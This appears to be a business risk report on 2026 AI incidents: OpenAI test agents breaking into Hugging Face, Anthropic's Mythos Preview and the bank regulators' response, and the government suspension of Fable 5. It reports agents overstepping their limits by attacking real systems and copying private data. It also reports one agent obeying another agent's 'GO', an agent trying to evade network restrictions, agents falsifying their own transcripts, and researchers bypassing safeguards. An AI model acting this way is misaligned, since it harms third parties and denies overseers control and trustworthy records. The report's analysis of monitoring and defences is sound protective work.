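Even if the hundredfold figure is right, the number of runs matters here too. If agents without safeguards overstep in one of every 50 runs they cannot finish, the safeguards cut that to one in 5,000, and a company with 20,000 such runs a year should still expect four oversteps. These rates are invented. The July test cannot provide real ones for business use, because its tasks were attacks on software and OpenAI let some agents work on them far longer than its products allow.

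The conditions that preceded the overstepping are better evidence, because they also occur in ordinary work. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. Agents that worked longer on a task were also more likely to join in.

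In an earlier case, during training on 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on linked files. The agent could not open the links, so it tried to bypass the network restrictions, but failed. The wholesaler's invoice agent would be in a similar position if an attachment were missing or a clerk were on leave, though it would have more safeguards.

Companies can also reasonably worry about agents that take instructions from each other. One agent in the July test wrote that it should not harm real systems, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A company that lets one agent pass work to another should therefore keep its approvals in a system that neither agent can write to. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. Since agents can respond differently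 to the same situation, good behaviour in a short pilot is weak evidence of how an agent will behave over the next thousand runs.

It is only partly reassuring that a research model was mainly responsible, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model, repeated one of the break-ins and copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Those agents ran without the safeguards that customers get, so it is important for a deployer to check whether its own access to a model includes all of those safeguards.

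### Records of who did what

Lowenstein Sandler expects regulators, insurers and courts to ask which system took an action, under whose authority and with what permissions, and whether the company can reconstruct the events. The wholesaler's log of the £38,000 payment contains little of this information. A fuller record would also show the model version, who started the task, the approval that allowed the agent to run, its permissions at the time, the document it was reading and each command it sent.

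Many of OpenAI's research runs had shared one login to an internal service, which makes it harder to tell which run did what. OpenAI began removing the shared login on 5 July.

An agent must not be able to edit the record of its own actions. METR found that agents had studied ways of altering their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small falsified passages. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors use. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber gave ITPro advice that is sensible whichever finding better describes the July logs. He said companies should log every action at system level, in a store the agent cannot alter, and check the agent's summary against that log.

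Companies also have to decide how long to keep these records. OpenAI's inquiry went back to 8 May, ten weeks before it identified its own agents as the attackers, so logs deleted after 30 days would not have covered the start of that period. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' activity logs. Keeping logs longer costs money, and logs that include invoices or emails give the company another store of confidential data to protect.

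### Long runs that nobody watches

Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background of a chat. He said the risk rises sharply when someone gives it a long, difficult task and walks away. OpenAI's figures on working time fit that view, though they come from one kind of test.

A deployer can limit an agent's time and spending and require it to report after a fixed number of failed attempts. Recorded Future suggests intervening when an agent uses an unusual amount of computing power or repeatedly tries to cross a boundary. The agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. If the wholesaler tells it only to "match every invoice", a single invoice with no order makes the task impossible. The agent can always finish if the wholesaler also lets it put unmatched invoices in an exceptions folder.

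Somebody must then respond to the alerts. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Nobody had to justify continuing on 27 June. A wholesaler without night staff could have the agent pause automatically instead, though false alarms would delay some payments.

### An incident plan for a supplier's software

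Lowenstein Sandler recommends rehearsing an incident in which the company does not know at first that its own agent is responsible. For example, a stranger might call the wholesaler on a Saturday to report that an intruder is using one of the wholesaler's addresses. The staff on duty need to know which agents are running, how to stop them without erasing evidence, and who may speak to the caller.

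A second exercise should reverse the roles, with the intruder turning out to be software run by a supplier. The company should still take the usual first steps of isolating the affected systems, replacing credentials and reporting the crime. Because the supplier both caused the problem and holds the best evidence, the company should then ask it in writing to preserve its logs before repairing anything. The request should go to the supplier's security and legal contacts as well as the account manager.

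Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on their own computers, which also kept stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model in advance. That is realistic for a technology company, but the wholesaler would do better to ask whether its security contractor has one.

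An operator cannot assume that the victim will be forgiving. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier on Security nevertheless asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against unauthorised access to computers. One reader replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the attack looked more like recklessness. It is also uncertain whether an operator's insurance would cover such an attack.

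### New questions for suppliers

The July attack suggests several questions that a supplier review could add.

| Question for the provider | Why July 2026 makes it relevant |
|---|---|
| Can unreleased models reach the internet during your tests, directly or through another system? | The model that led the attack was never for sale, so no review of OpenAI's products would have covered it |
| Which safeguards do you switch off for tests, and what replaces them? | OpenAI monitored many training runs, but not these tests |
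| Who can stop a test, and how quickly must they decide? | Staff on call let the test continue on 27 June |
| Could a test reach our data or credentials? | Agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, although OpenAI found no effect on customer data |
| How soon will you tell organisations that your agents may have reached? | Hugging Face heard nine days after the break-in began |
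| Who investigates afterwards, and what may they publish? | OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry and could redact non-public information |

For the last question, METR has set out what an independent inquiry should establish. According to The Decoder, this includes which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, whether the behaviour came from particular training runs, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. A buyer could ask its provider to publish answers on these points after any serious incident.

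A large bank may get a reply from a provider, but the wholesaler, which has a contract only with a software vendor, probably won't. It can ask the vendor to pass on any notice it receives. It can also seek the contract term that Lowenstein Sandler suggests for shared platforms, which requires notice when an incident that began elsewhere reaches the customer's systems. None of this protects a company from a provider it has no dealings with, so it also needs the defences it would use against any other intruder.

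The clearest changes came from companies directly involved. Hugging Face tightened controls on its servers and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Kahn reports that Anthropic paused some training and high-risk tests and set stricter requirements for outside testers. Among companies that only use agents, there was more advice than visible action. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on 27 July after hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed it. ITPro's article names no company that changed its practice, and its four experts all come from security firms or software businesses.

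### One model monitoring another

OpenAI's main remedy is to have models read the written reasoning of other models and raise an alarm. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI tested this retrospectively, after using what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The result is therefore weak evidence that the system would catch a different attack.

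Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who worked with METR, had to rely on AI models to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. He found that their analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Kahn reports. Kahn concludes that this kind of monitoring may not be a very effective defence. But detecting that something is wrong, as an alarm must, is easier than reconstructing a complicated sequence of events, as Greenblatt's models had to. Hugging Face's AI-assisted alarm did detect the intrusion.

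False alarms are a more ordinary limitation. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agent tasks a year and ten go seriously wrong. If its monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 0.5% of the harmless tasks, staff would receive about 259 alerts a year, roughly one each working day, and only nine would be real. That is manageable if somebody investigates every alert, but reviewers' attention can fade, as it does with approval requests.

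A monitor may also share the weaknesses of the model it watches, especially if both come from the same provider. Reading a model's reasoning works only while the model writes it in ordinary language, and Greenblatt warns that this may not last. Kahn prefers strict permissions and real-time monitoring of network activity, since companies guard against dishonest employees without reading their minds. The wholesaler could start by letting its invoice agent connect only to the ledger, the document store and the bank, and by setting an alert for any attempt to connect to anything else.

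## A new model changes the threat to banks: Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The same day, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of several large American banks about it. Most banks could not get access to the model, but the threat to them depended on what attackers might soon be able to do with a similar one.

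### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that Claude Mythos Preview is a large advance in finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and in building exploits, which are working methods of using them. The company wrote that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine.

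Before offering any model of this class to the general public, Anthropic wanted better safeguards to detect and block dangerous uses. In the meantime it set up Project Glasswing, which gave access for defensive work to 11 named partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

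By 22 May, when Anthropic published an update, outside security firms had checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse). About 91% of those checked were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. A bank that accepted the model's severity ratings without checking them would therefore have misdirected a good part of its repair work.

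### Independent tests and the case for calm

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports the claim about exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete one before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network that no model had successfully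 attacked before.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute told the model to attack, placed it inside the network and let it process up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Nobody defended the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. The institute could not say how the model would perform against well-defended ones. A large bank employs people to watch for intruders, so these results may be more worrying for its smaller suppliers than for the bank.

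Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. On about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit building, the version given to partners was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

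The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also given companies money to look for them. The startup AISLE claims that small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. However, several AI scanners had reportedly checked curl already, and a bank's older payment software may never have been checked that way.

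### The meeting at the Treasury

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held their meeting at the Treasury in Washington. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, but JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not. Bloomberg cites unnamed sources for the attendance list and the meeting's purpose. Reuters cited two sources of its own for the warning, in a report that RTÉ carried as *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. The Federal Reserve declined to comment.

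Asked on Fox News about the meeting, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentions discussions with officials but no such agreement.

Ovais Rehman Shah writes in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. He argues that this could hurt the banks that attended. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware must respond to warnings about central risks, and after a breach, shareholders could claim that the Treasury Secretary had personally given such a warning. No court has decided whether that claim would succeed. A bank that attended would be wise to write down what its chief executive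 heard, take it to the board's risk committee and record what the committee decided.

US regulators had still set no formal expectations by 29 May, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). On 3 June, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained to Bessent that he had "merely convened a meeting" and asked for access to the model. She also objected to a proposed rule that would stop bank examiners from acting on a weakness when material financial harm was possible but not likely. Likely harm would be hard to show for a flaw that nobody has yet exploited. In her letter, she asked the Treasury eight sets of questions, including what it had done about suppliers that many banks share.

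### What supervisors elsewhere asked for

The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April, Bloomberg reported. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission wrote to financial firms telling them to strengthen their defences (Das and Panda, 2026, *Banking sector buckles up to tackle rising cybersecurity risks from Mythos*). The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, called them to a special meeting in May and then sent them written demands.

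On 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, gave the banks until 31 October to submit an action plan with named responsibilities, resources and dates. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked them to start by protecting internet-facing systems, installing security fixes faster, improving monitoring and checking whether their suppliers could keep up. In the longer term, they were to replace obsolete technology and practise recovering from attacks. She postponed the ECB's annual IT questionnaire by five months so that banks could focus on this work.

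The letter went to 110 banks, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Pape's *ECB tells banks* points out that they include the euro-area subsidiaries of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. Some American groups therefore had a European deadline before any formal American one.

In November, the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). Most were ordinary weaknesses of a kind supervisors had complained about for years, and better attack tools make them more dangerous.

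### A higher score with nothing new deployed

A hypothetical bank lists "intruder exploits an unpatched flaw" in its risk register. Before April, it scored the inherent risk at 20 by multiplying a likelihood of 4 by an impact of 5. Its main control, a rule that staff install fixes within 30 days, lowered the likelihood to 2 and the residual risk to 10, within the board's limit of 12.

The bank now expects exploits to become cheaper and faster to build, so it raises the inherent likelihood to 5, for a score of 25. The 30-day rule also protects the bank less, because it was based on attackers usually needing weeks. If the rule lowers the likelihood only to 4, the residual risk is 20. The inherent score has risen from 20 to 25 and the residual score from 10 to 20, even though the bank's systems and controls haven't changed.

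Buch asked banks to review their risk appetite for their own use of such models and their "indirect exposure to them". The bank could do that by naming an owner to rescore the entry whenever a provider or testing body reports a large gain in models' attack skills.

The bank may also have to change how it ranks flaws. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) quotes several unnamed sources who said the model was expert at chaining lower-risk vulnerabilities into a serious one. A bank that fixes critical flaws in days but leaves minor ones for months assumes that an attacker will use each flaw alone.

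### The patch window

When a software maker discovers a flaw, it publishes a fix, or patch, which the bank tests before installing. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said this used to take weeks but can now be done "maybe in 30 minutes", according to The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026). If attackers learn of a flaw only from its patch, the bank is exposed from when they build an exploit until it installs the patch.

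In the example below, the bank used to receive ten serious patches a month and took 21 days to apply each one, while attackers took 14 days to build an exploit. The later rows use 36 patches a month, in line with the rise that Epoch AI found for May. A flaw-day is one flaw left open for one day after an exploit exists.

| Situation | Patches a month | Days to install | Days to exploit | Exposure in flaw-days a month |
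|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 21 | 14 | 70 |
| Exploits arrive within an hour | 10 | 21 | about 0 | 210 |
| More patches as well | 36 | 21 | about 0 | 756 |
| Bank installs in five days | 36 | 5 | about 0 | 180 |

Even after cutting its installation time by three-quarters, the bank has more than twice its original exposure. It would have to install every patch in just under two days to get back to 70 flaw-days. These figures overstate the danger in one respect, since attackers won't build and use an exploit for every flaw.

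UK Finance, the British banking trade body, warns that faster patching could cause outages and "change fatigue". Suppose one patch in 200 causes an outage after three weeks of testing, but one in 50 does after five days. The bank would go from one outage every 20 months to one about every six weeks. If only six of the 36 patches affect internet-facing systems, the bank could rush those and test the other 30 for the full three weeks. It would then have an outage roughly every four months. Its internal systems would stay exposed for longer, so this works only if an intruder cannot easily reach them.

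Installing patches quickly doesn't protect a bank from a flaw that has no patch yet. Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some of the volunteers who maintain open-source software asked it to slow down its reports. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed, although many were still within the usual 90-day period for repairs. Large suppliers can be slow too. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls in December for European authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Until a patch exists, an attacker who finds the flaw independently can use it, and the bank depends on separating its systems from each other, limiting access, spotting intruders and keeping backups that intruders cannot reach.

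### What the banks did

The banks themselves have disclosed little. Unnamed sources told Reuters in May that Mythos Preview was finding hundreds to thousands of low- and moderate-severity vulnerabilities at the banks that used it. In some cases, staff were patching in days what might previously have waited weeks. Banks were also under pressure to upgrade old technology at the end of its software support, and the extra work could force them to take systems offline more often. Anthropic says the model helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but that case involved a hijacked email account and fake phone calls and has little to do with patching.

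### Banks with access and banks without

By May, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had access, according to Reuters. They could search their own code for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. European banks had been refused access. Elderson called this "unfortunate" but "not an excuse for inaction", and hoped that American banks would share what they learned. Smaller US banks also lacked the computing power to use the model, and it cost five times as much as Anthropic's leading public one.

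Banks without access still got some of the benefit. Larger US banks were passing findings to smaller ones, and a repair to a common browser or operating system protects everyone who installs it. But attackers can learn from each repair where the flaw was, so a bank that patches slowly can be worse off because others searched faster. Nobody else will search a bank's private code for it. Restricting the model did slow attackers down, since a general release in April would have given it to attackers and the excluded banks at the same time.

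The head start was short. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 soon matched the version of Mythos Preview that the AI Security Institute had first tested. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing and predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it opened a wider programme that let security professionals apply for access.

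Cost may be a more lasting source of inequality. At Anthropic's list prices of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, an attempt on the institute's simulated network that used the full token budget would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. With three successes in ten attempts, each takeover would cost about $8,000 to $42,000. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, quotes Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will spend using them. The curl result suggests a limit to this spending, because well-searched code may have few flaws left to find, but most banks' code has probably not been searched nearly that thoroughly.

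### The risk of saying no

A purchase committee usually scores the risks of adopting a model. If it rejects the model, it closes the file without counting the flaws the model would have found, which stay in the bank's software. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) call swift adoption of advanced models for finding and fixing flaws "essential". Buch was more cautious and asked banks to assess the benefits and risks of such tools before adopting them, and to keep people in charge of them.

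Refusing Mythos Preview is a smaller risk than refusing every model, because the bank could still use models on general sale, such as Opus 4.7. Anthropic says customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. A bank that builds its defences around a restricted model can also lose access to it. In June, the US government suspended access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The committee could ask for a trial on a copy of some of the bank's older code, with no connection to live systems. If the model finds no more real flaws per hour of staff time than the bank's existing scanner, the committee has a good reason to refuse it. If it finds many more, the committee should also record the risk of refusing it in the register.

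## A model is withdrawn overnight: Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. At 5:21pm Washington time that Friday, it received a US government order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. It also switched off Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only selected security partners could use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that the company's other models would keep working.

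The order was a private letter from the Commerce Department. It required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had long advised publicly that using software over the internet was not an export. A company that asked its lawyers about this risk in May would probably have heard that export rules did not cover a hosted model.

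Published accounts differ on when the models came back. Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes technology briefs, first reported a return around 18 or 19 June and later corrected this. S&P Global (2026) described the government's reversal as partial. That fits Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which reports that the letter of 26 June let approved organisations use Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 restricted.

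On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 1 July as the day access returned, so customers went 18 full days without the model. Anthropic gave no date for Amazon, Google or Microsoft's platforms, so customers who bought the model there may have waited longer.

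The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same code. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Whoever was right, customers lost the model because of what other people could make it do and how officials reacted, neither of which a supplier review would normally consider.

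The damage seems to have been small, mainly because the model had been on sale for only three days. Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, says in *Total Recall* that a substantial effect on large companies is unlikely because most had not yet built the model into their products.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, has some Canadian developers working in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It is hard to see how a company could depend so heavily on a model after three days, especially with Anthropic's older models still available. Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the court did not decide whether the order was lawful.

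### Neither an outage nor a retirement

Most companies already have a plan for outages. An outage usually lasts minutes or hours and the provider's engineers can fix it, so waiting is often reasonable. A scheduled retirement comes with a date, which gives the customer time to test a successor. A withdrawal like this one comes without notice and has no known end, and the provider cannot reverse it without the government's agreement. Forrester adds that the law may prohibit a provider from warning its customers.

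Availability, the usual measure of reliability, doesn't capture this risk well. A provider that promises 99% availability can be down for about 88 hours a year and still keep its promise. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 432 hours, nearly five times as long, and a refund tied to that promise may not apply if the contract excludes outages caused by government orders.

The customer has to decide whether to wait or move to another model. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, a note from the advisory firm Gartner, Mesaglio, D'Hoinne and colleagues (2026) tell security chiefs to set a limit on how long they will wait for products built on Mythos 5. Suppose the wholesaler loses £2,000 a day in overtime and late fees without its invoice agent, and moving to another model costs £12,000. It could wait six days, until its losses equal the cost of moving, and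 then move.

Under that rule, the wholesaler never pays more than twice what it would have paid had it known how long the suspension would last. At worst it spends £24,000, when moving immediately would have cost £12,000. Waiting all 18 days would have cost £36,000. This assumes the replacement can start work on the seventh day, which is realistic only if somebody has already tested it.

A sudden withdrawal can also interrupt an agent halfway through a job. If the wholesaler's agent has scheduled a payment but not yet marked the invoice as paid, a clerk or a second agent may pay it again on Monday. The ledger therefore needs to record each completed step, and the payment system should reject a second payment for the same invoice.

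### Which processes to deal with first

A company first has to find out where it uses the model. Some software switches to the newest version automatically, so it could have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June and stopped working three days later without anyone having chosen the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends checking aliases (names that point to the current version) and routing rules as well as the model's own name. Forrester suggests asking software suppliers which models their products contain and whether they have tested a fallback model. The wholesaler would have to ask its payroll bureau the same questions.

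Mesaglio and colleagues then advise ranking the affected processes by business criticality, autonomy, reversibility and dependence on the model, and starting with critical processes that run with little supervision. Suppose the wholesaler used Fable 5 to run its invoice agent and to rewrite its old stock-control program.

| | Invoice agent | Rewriting the stock program |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | High: unpaid suppliers may stop delivering | Low: the old program still runs |
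| Autonomy | High: it schedules payments by itself | Low: a developer reviews every change |
| Reversibility | Low: the bank may be unable to recall a payment | High: the developer can discard a draft |
| Dependence on the model | Low: several models can match invoices to orders | High: in trials, older models lost track of so large a program |
| Response | Move to a tested fallback, and have clerks pay urgent bills until then | Pause until the model returns |

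The invoice agent comes first in the ranking, although it depends less on Fable 5. If the wholesaler scored each criterion from one to five and added up the scores, it would know which process to deal with first but not what to do about it. The level of dependence matters most when choosing a remedy, because it determines whether another model can take over.

Processes that are both critical and dependent on one model are the hardest to protect. Mesaglio and colleagues say this work may have to "fail back" to people, and they recommend keeping some employees able to do it by hand. Those employees may be too few to handle the normal volume. If the agent handled 300 invoices a day and two remaining clerks could process 60 each, 180 would go unprocessed every day. By the time Fable 5 returned, 12 working days later, the backlog would be 2,160 invoices. The wholesaler could manage that if the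 clerks started with the bills due soonest, but they would have to sort the bills by due date without the agent.

### Why a second supplier is not enough

A fallback model can keep a process running but make it less safe. It may interpret the wholesaler's instruction about bank details differently, or need it worded differently, so the residual risk score of 6 may no longer hold. Staff would also be switching models in a hurry. A gate inside the payment system would work with either model, but the other controls need to be tested with the fallback before an emergency. The committee should also approve the fallback before then.

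Mesaglio and colleagues tell companies not to rely on the replacement a provider chooses automatically, and to pause any work that could not tolerate a change in safety behaviour or in how the model uses tools. They also warn that companies that changed their security controls when they upgraded to Fable 5 would need to restore the old ones when they moved back. Greenberg Traurig adds that a switch may require companies to review data rules and their promises to customers. A contract that lets a company send client files to one named provider may not allow it to send them to another.

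The original model may also have changed by the time it returns. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new safety filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so one job may involve two models. A company should therefore test the restored model as it would a new one. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that standard Enterprise seats include no Fable 5 use, so those customers must buy credits for it.

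An older model from the same provider was a workable fallback in June. Earlier in the year, it would have been less useful to a company with military contracts, because a company that obeyed a Pentagon order would have had to stop using all of Anthropic's models, even though they still worked. In March 2026, federal agencies moved away from Anthropic's products amid a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over military use of its models. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its contractors, suppliers and partners not to do business with the company, according to Gartner's *Anthropic-Pentagon Rift Signals a Sovereign AI Reckoning* (2026). *Who pulls the plug* (2026), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that a federal judge later ruled that the government could not enforce the order.

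A fallback from a different provider would have helped in that case, but two providers can still lose service for the same reason. Suppose a company uses two models, each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 53 minutes. If instead half of each model's 88 hours of downtime has a shared cause that takes both down at once, both are down for at least 44 hours.

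Adding a third model exposed to the same shared cause would barely change this, because all three would still be down for those 44 hours. Reducing the downtime that has a shared cause helps much more. But even if only a hundredth of each model's downtime had a shared cause, the two models would still be down together for nearly twice as long as if their outages were independent.

A buyer's two providers may fail together because they rent computers from the same cloud company, or because the buyer reaches both through one vendor's software. When one provider fails, its customers may also overload the other. In June, the shared cause was the government, which asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners while it was restricting Fable 5, DW reports. A company that wanted the newest model might have been unable to get one from either provider, although both still sold older models.

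Forrester calls it "wrong" to respond by moving to a non-American provider, since European and Chinese models also carry export and government risks. But it suggests considering providers in other regions as backups. These recommendations are consistent, because a company that switches from one sole supplier to another still depends on one government's decisions. With suppliers in two regions, it would lose both only if two governments acted at once or the suppliers shared some other weakness.

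The next suspension may affect customers unequally. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. A British wholesaler would then have lost the model while its American competitors kept it. An American firm with foreign staff would have had to decide who could use it, including through an internal tool that sends employees' requests to the model.

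### What the contract gives the customer

Most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulation, according to Mishcon de Reya. Mesaglio and colleagues say most enterprise agreements were not written with a government suspension in mind. Both can be true, because a general clause may permit the suspension without settling whether the customer must keep paying or when the customer may end the agreement.

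Under its commercial terms, Anthropic accepts "no liability" for a customer's losses from a suspension, as quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Legion sued the government rather than Anthropic, though its complaint claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

A contract cannot guarantee advance notice of an order that takes effect immediately. In its consumer terms, Anthropic promises only to try to give notice, with an exception for legal orders. A business could reasonably ask for notice as soon as the law allows, an explanation of which services are affected, and regular updates. The wholesaler's software vendor should have to pass on such notices within a few hours, including at weekends.

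Refunds cover only a small part of the loss. Tech Jacks Solutions, relying on a Forbes report, described a refund offer that closed on 20 June and told readers to confirm the terms with Anthropic. If the wholesaler paid £30,000 a year for its agent, a refund for 18 days would be about £1,500, while it would lose £36,000 if it waited. For a company that has committed to large spending in advance, whether the commitment shrinks during a suspension matters more than a refund.

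The most useful exit term is probably the right to leave without penalty after a fixed period, such as ten days, and recover any prepaid fees. The company also needs to take its instructions, test cases and logs with it, in a form another supplier can use. Some vendors may refuse or charge for this, and a small buyer has little bargaining power, but it can keep its own copies from the start.

A company that sells a service built on the model should also check its promises to its own customers. They may still be entitled to a working product during a suspension, even if the provider owes the company nothing. A force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing, may help, but only if it covers government action against a supplier. The company would also need evidence, and Greenberg Traurig recommends recording when access stopped and which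 model replaced the suspended one.

### Running a model on the company's own servers

A provider cannot remotely switch off or change an open-weight model that a company has downloaded and runs on its own computers, so the company can keep using the same version for as long as it likes. Confidential invoices also stay inside the company, an advantage Hugging Face had in July when it analysed the attack on its servers. A government could still prohibit the use of a particular model, but the company would not lose access because of an order addressed to someone else.

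In return, the company takes over the provider's work of securing the servers, updating the software that runs the model and checking that the downloaded file is genuine. It also loses the provider's filters and monitoring. OpenAI found that customer safeguards could cut break-in attempts more than a hundredfold, which suggests that this loss may matter a lot, at least for models skilled at hacking. Nobody at the wholesaler does this work now, and a neglected server holding supplier records could be a bigger risk than another suspension.

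Performance is the other drawback. An open-weight model may be good enough to match invoices but not to rewrite the stock program, which is the job the wholesaler chose Fable 5 to do. A pinned model also falls further behind each time providers release better ones. The company can download a newer version, but then it has to repeat its tests.

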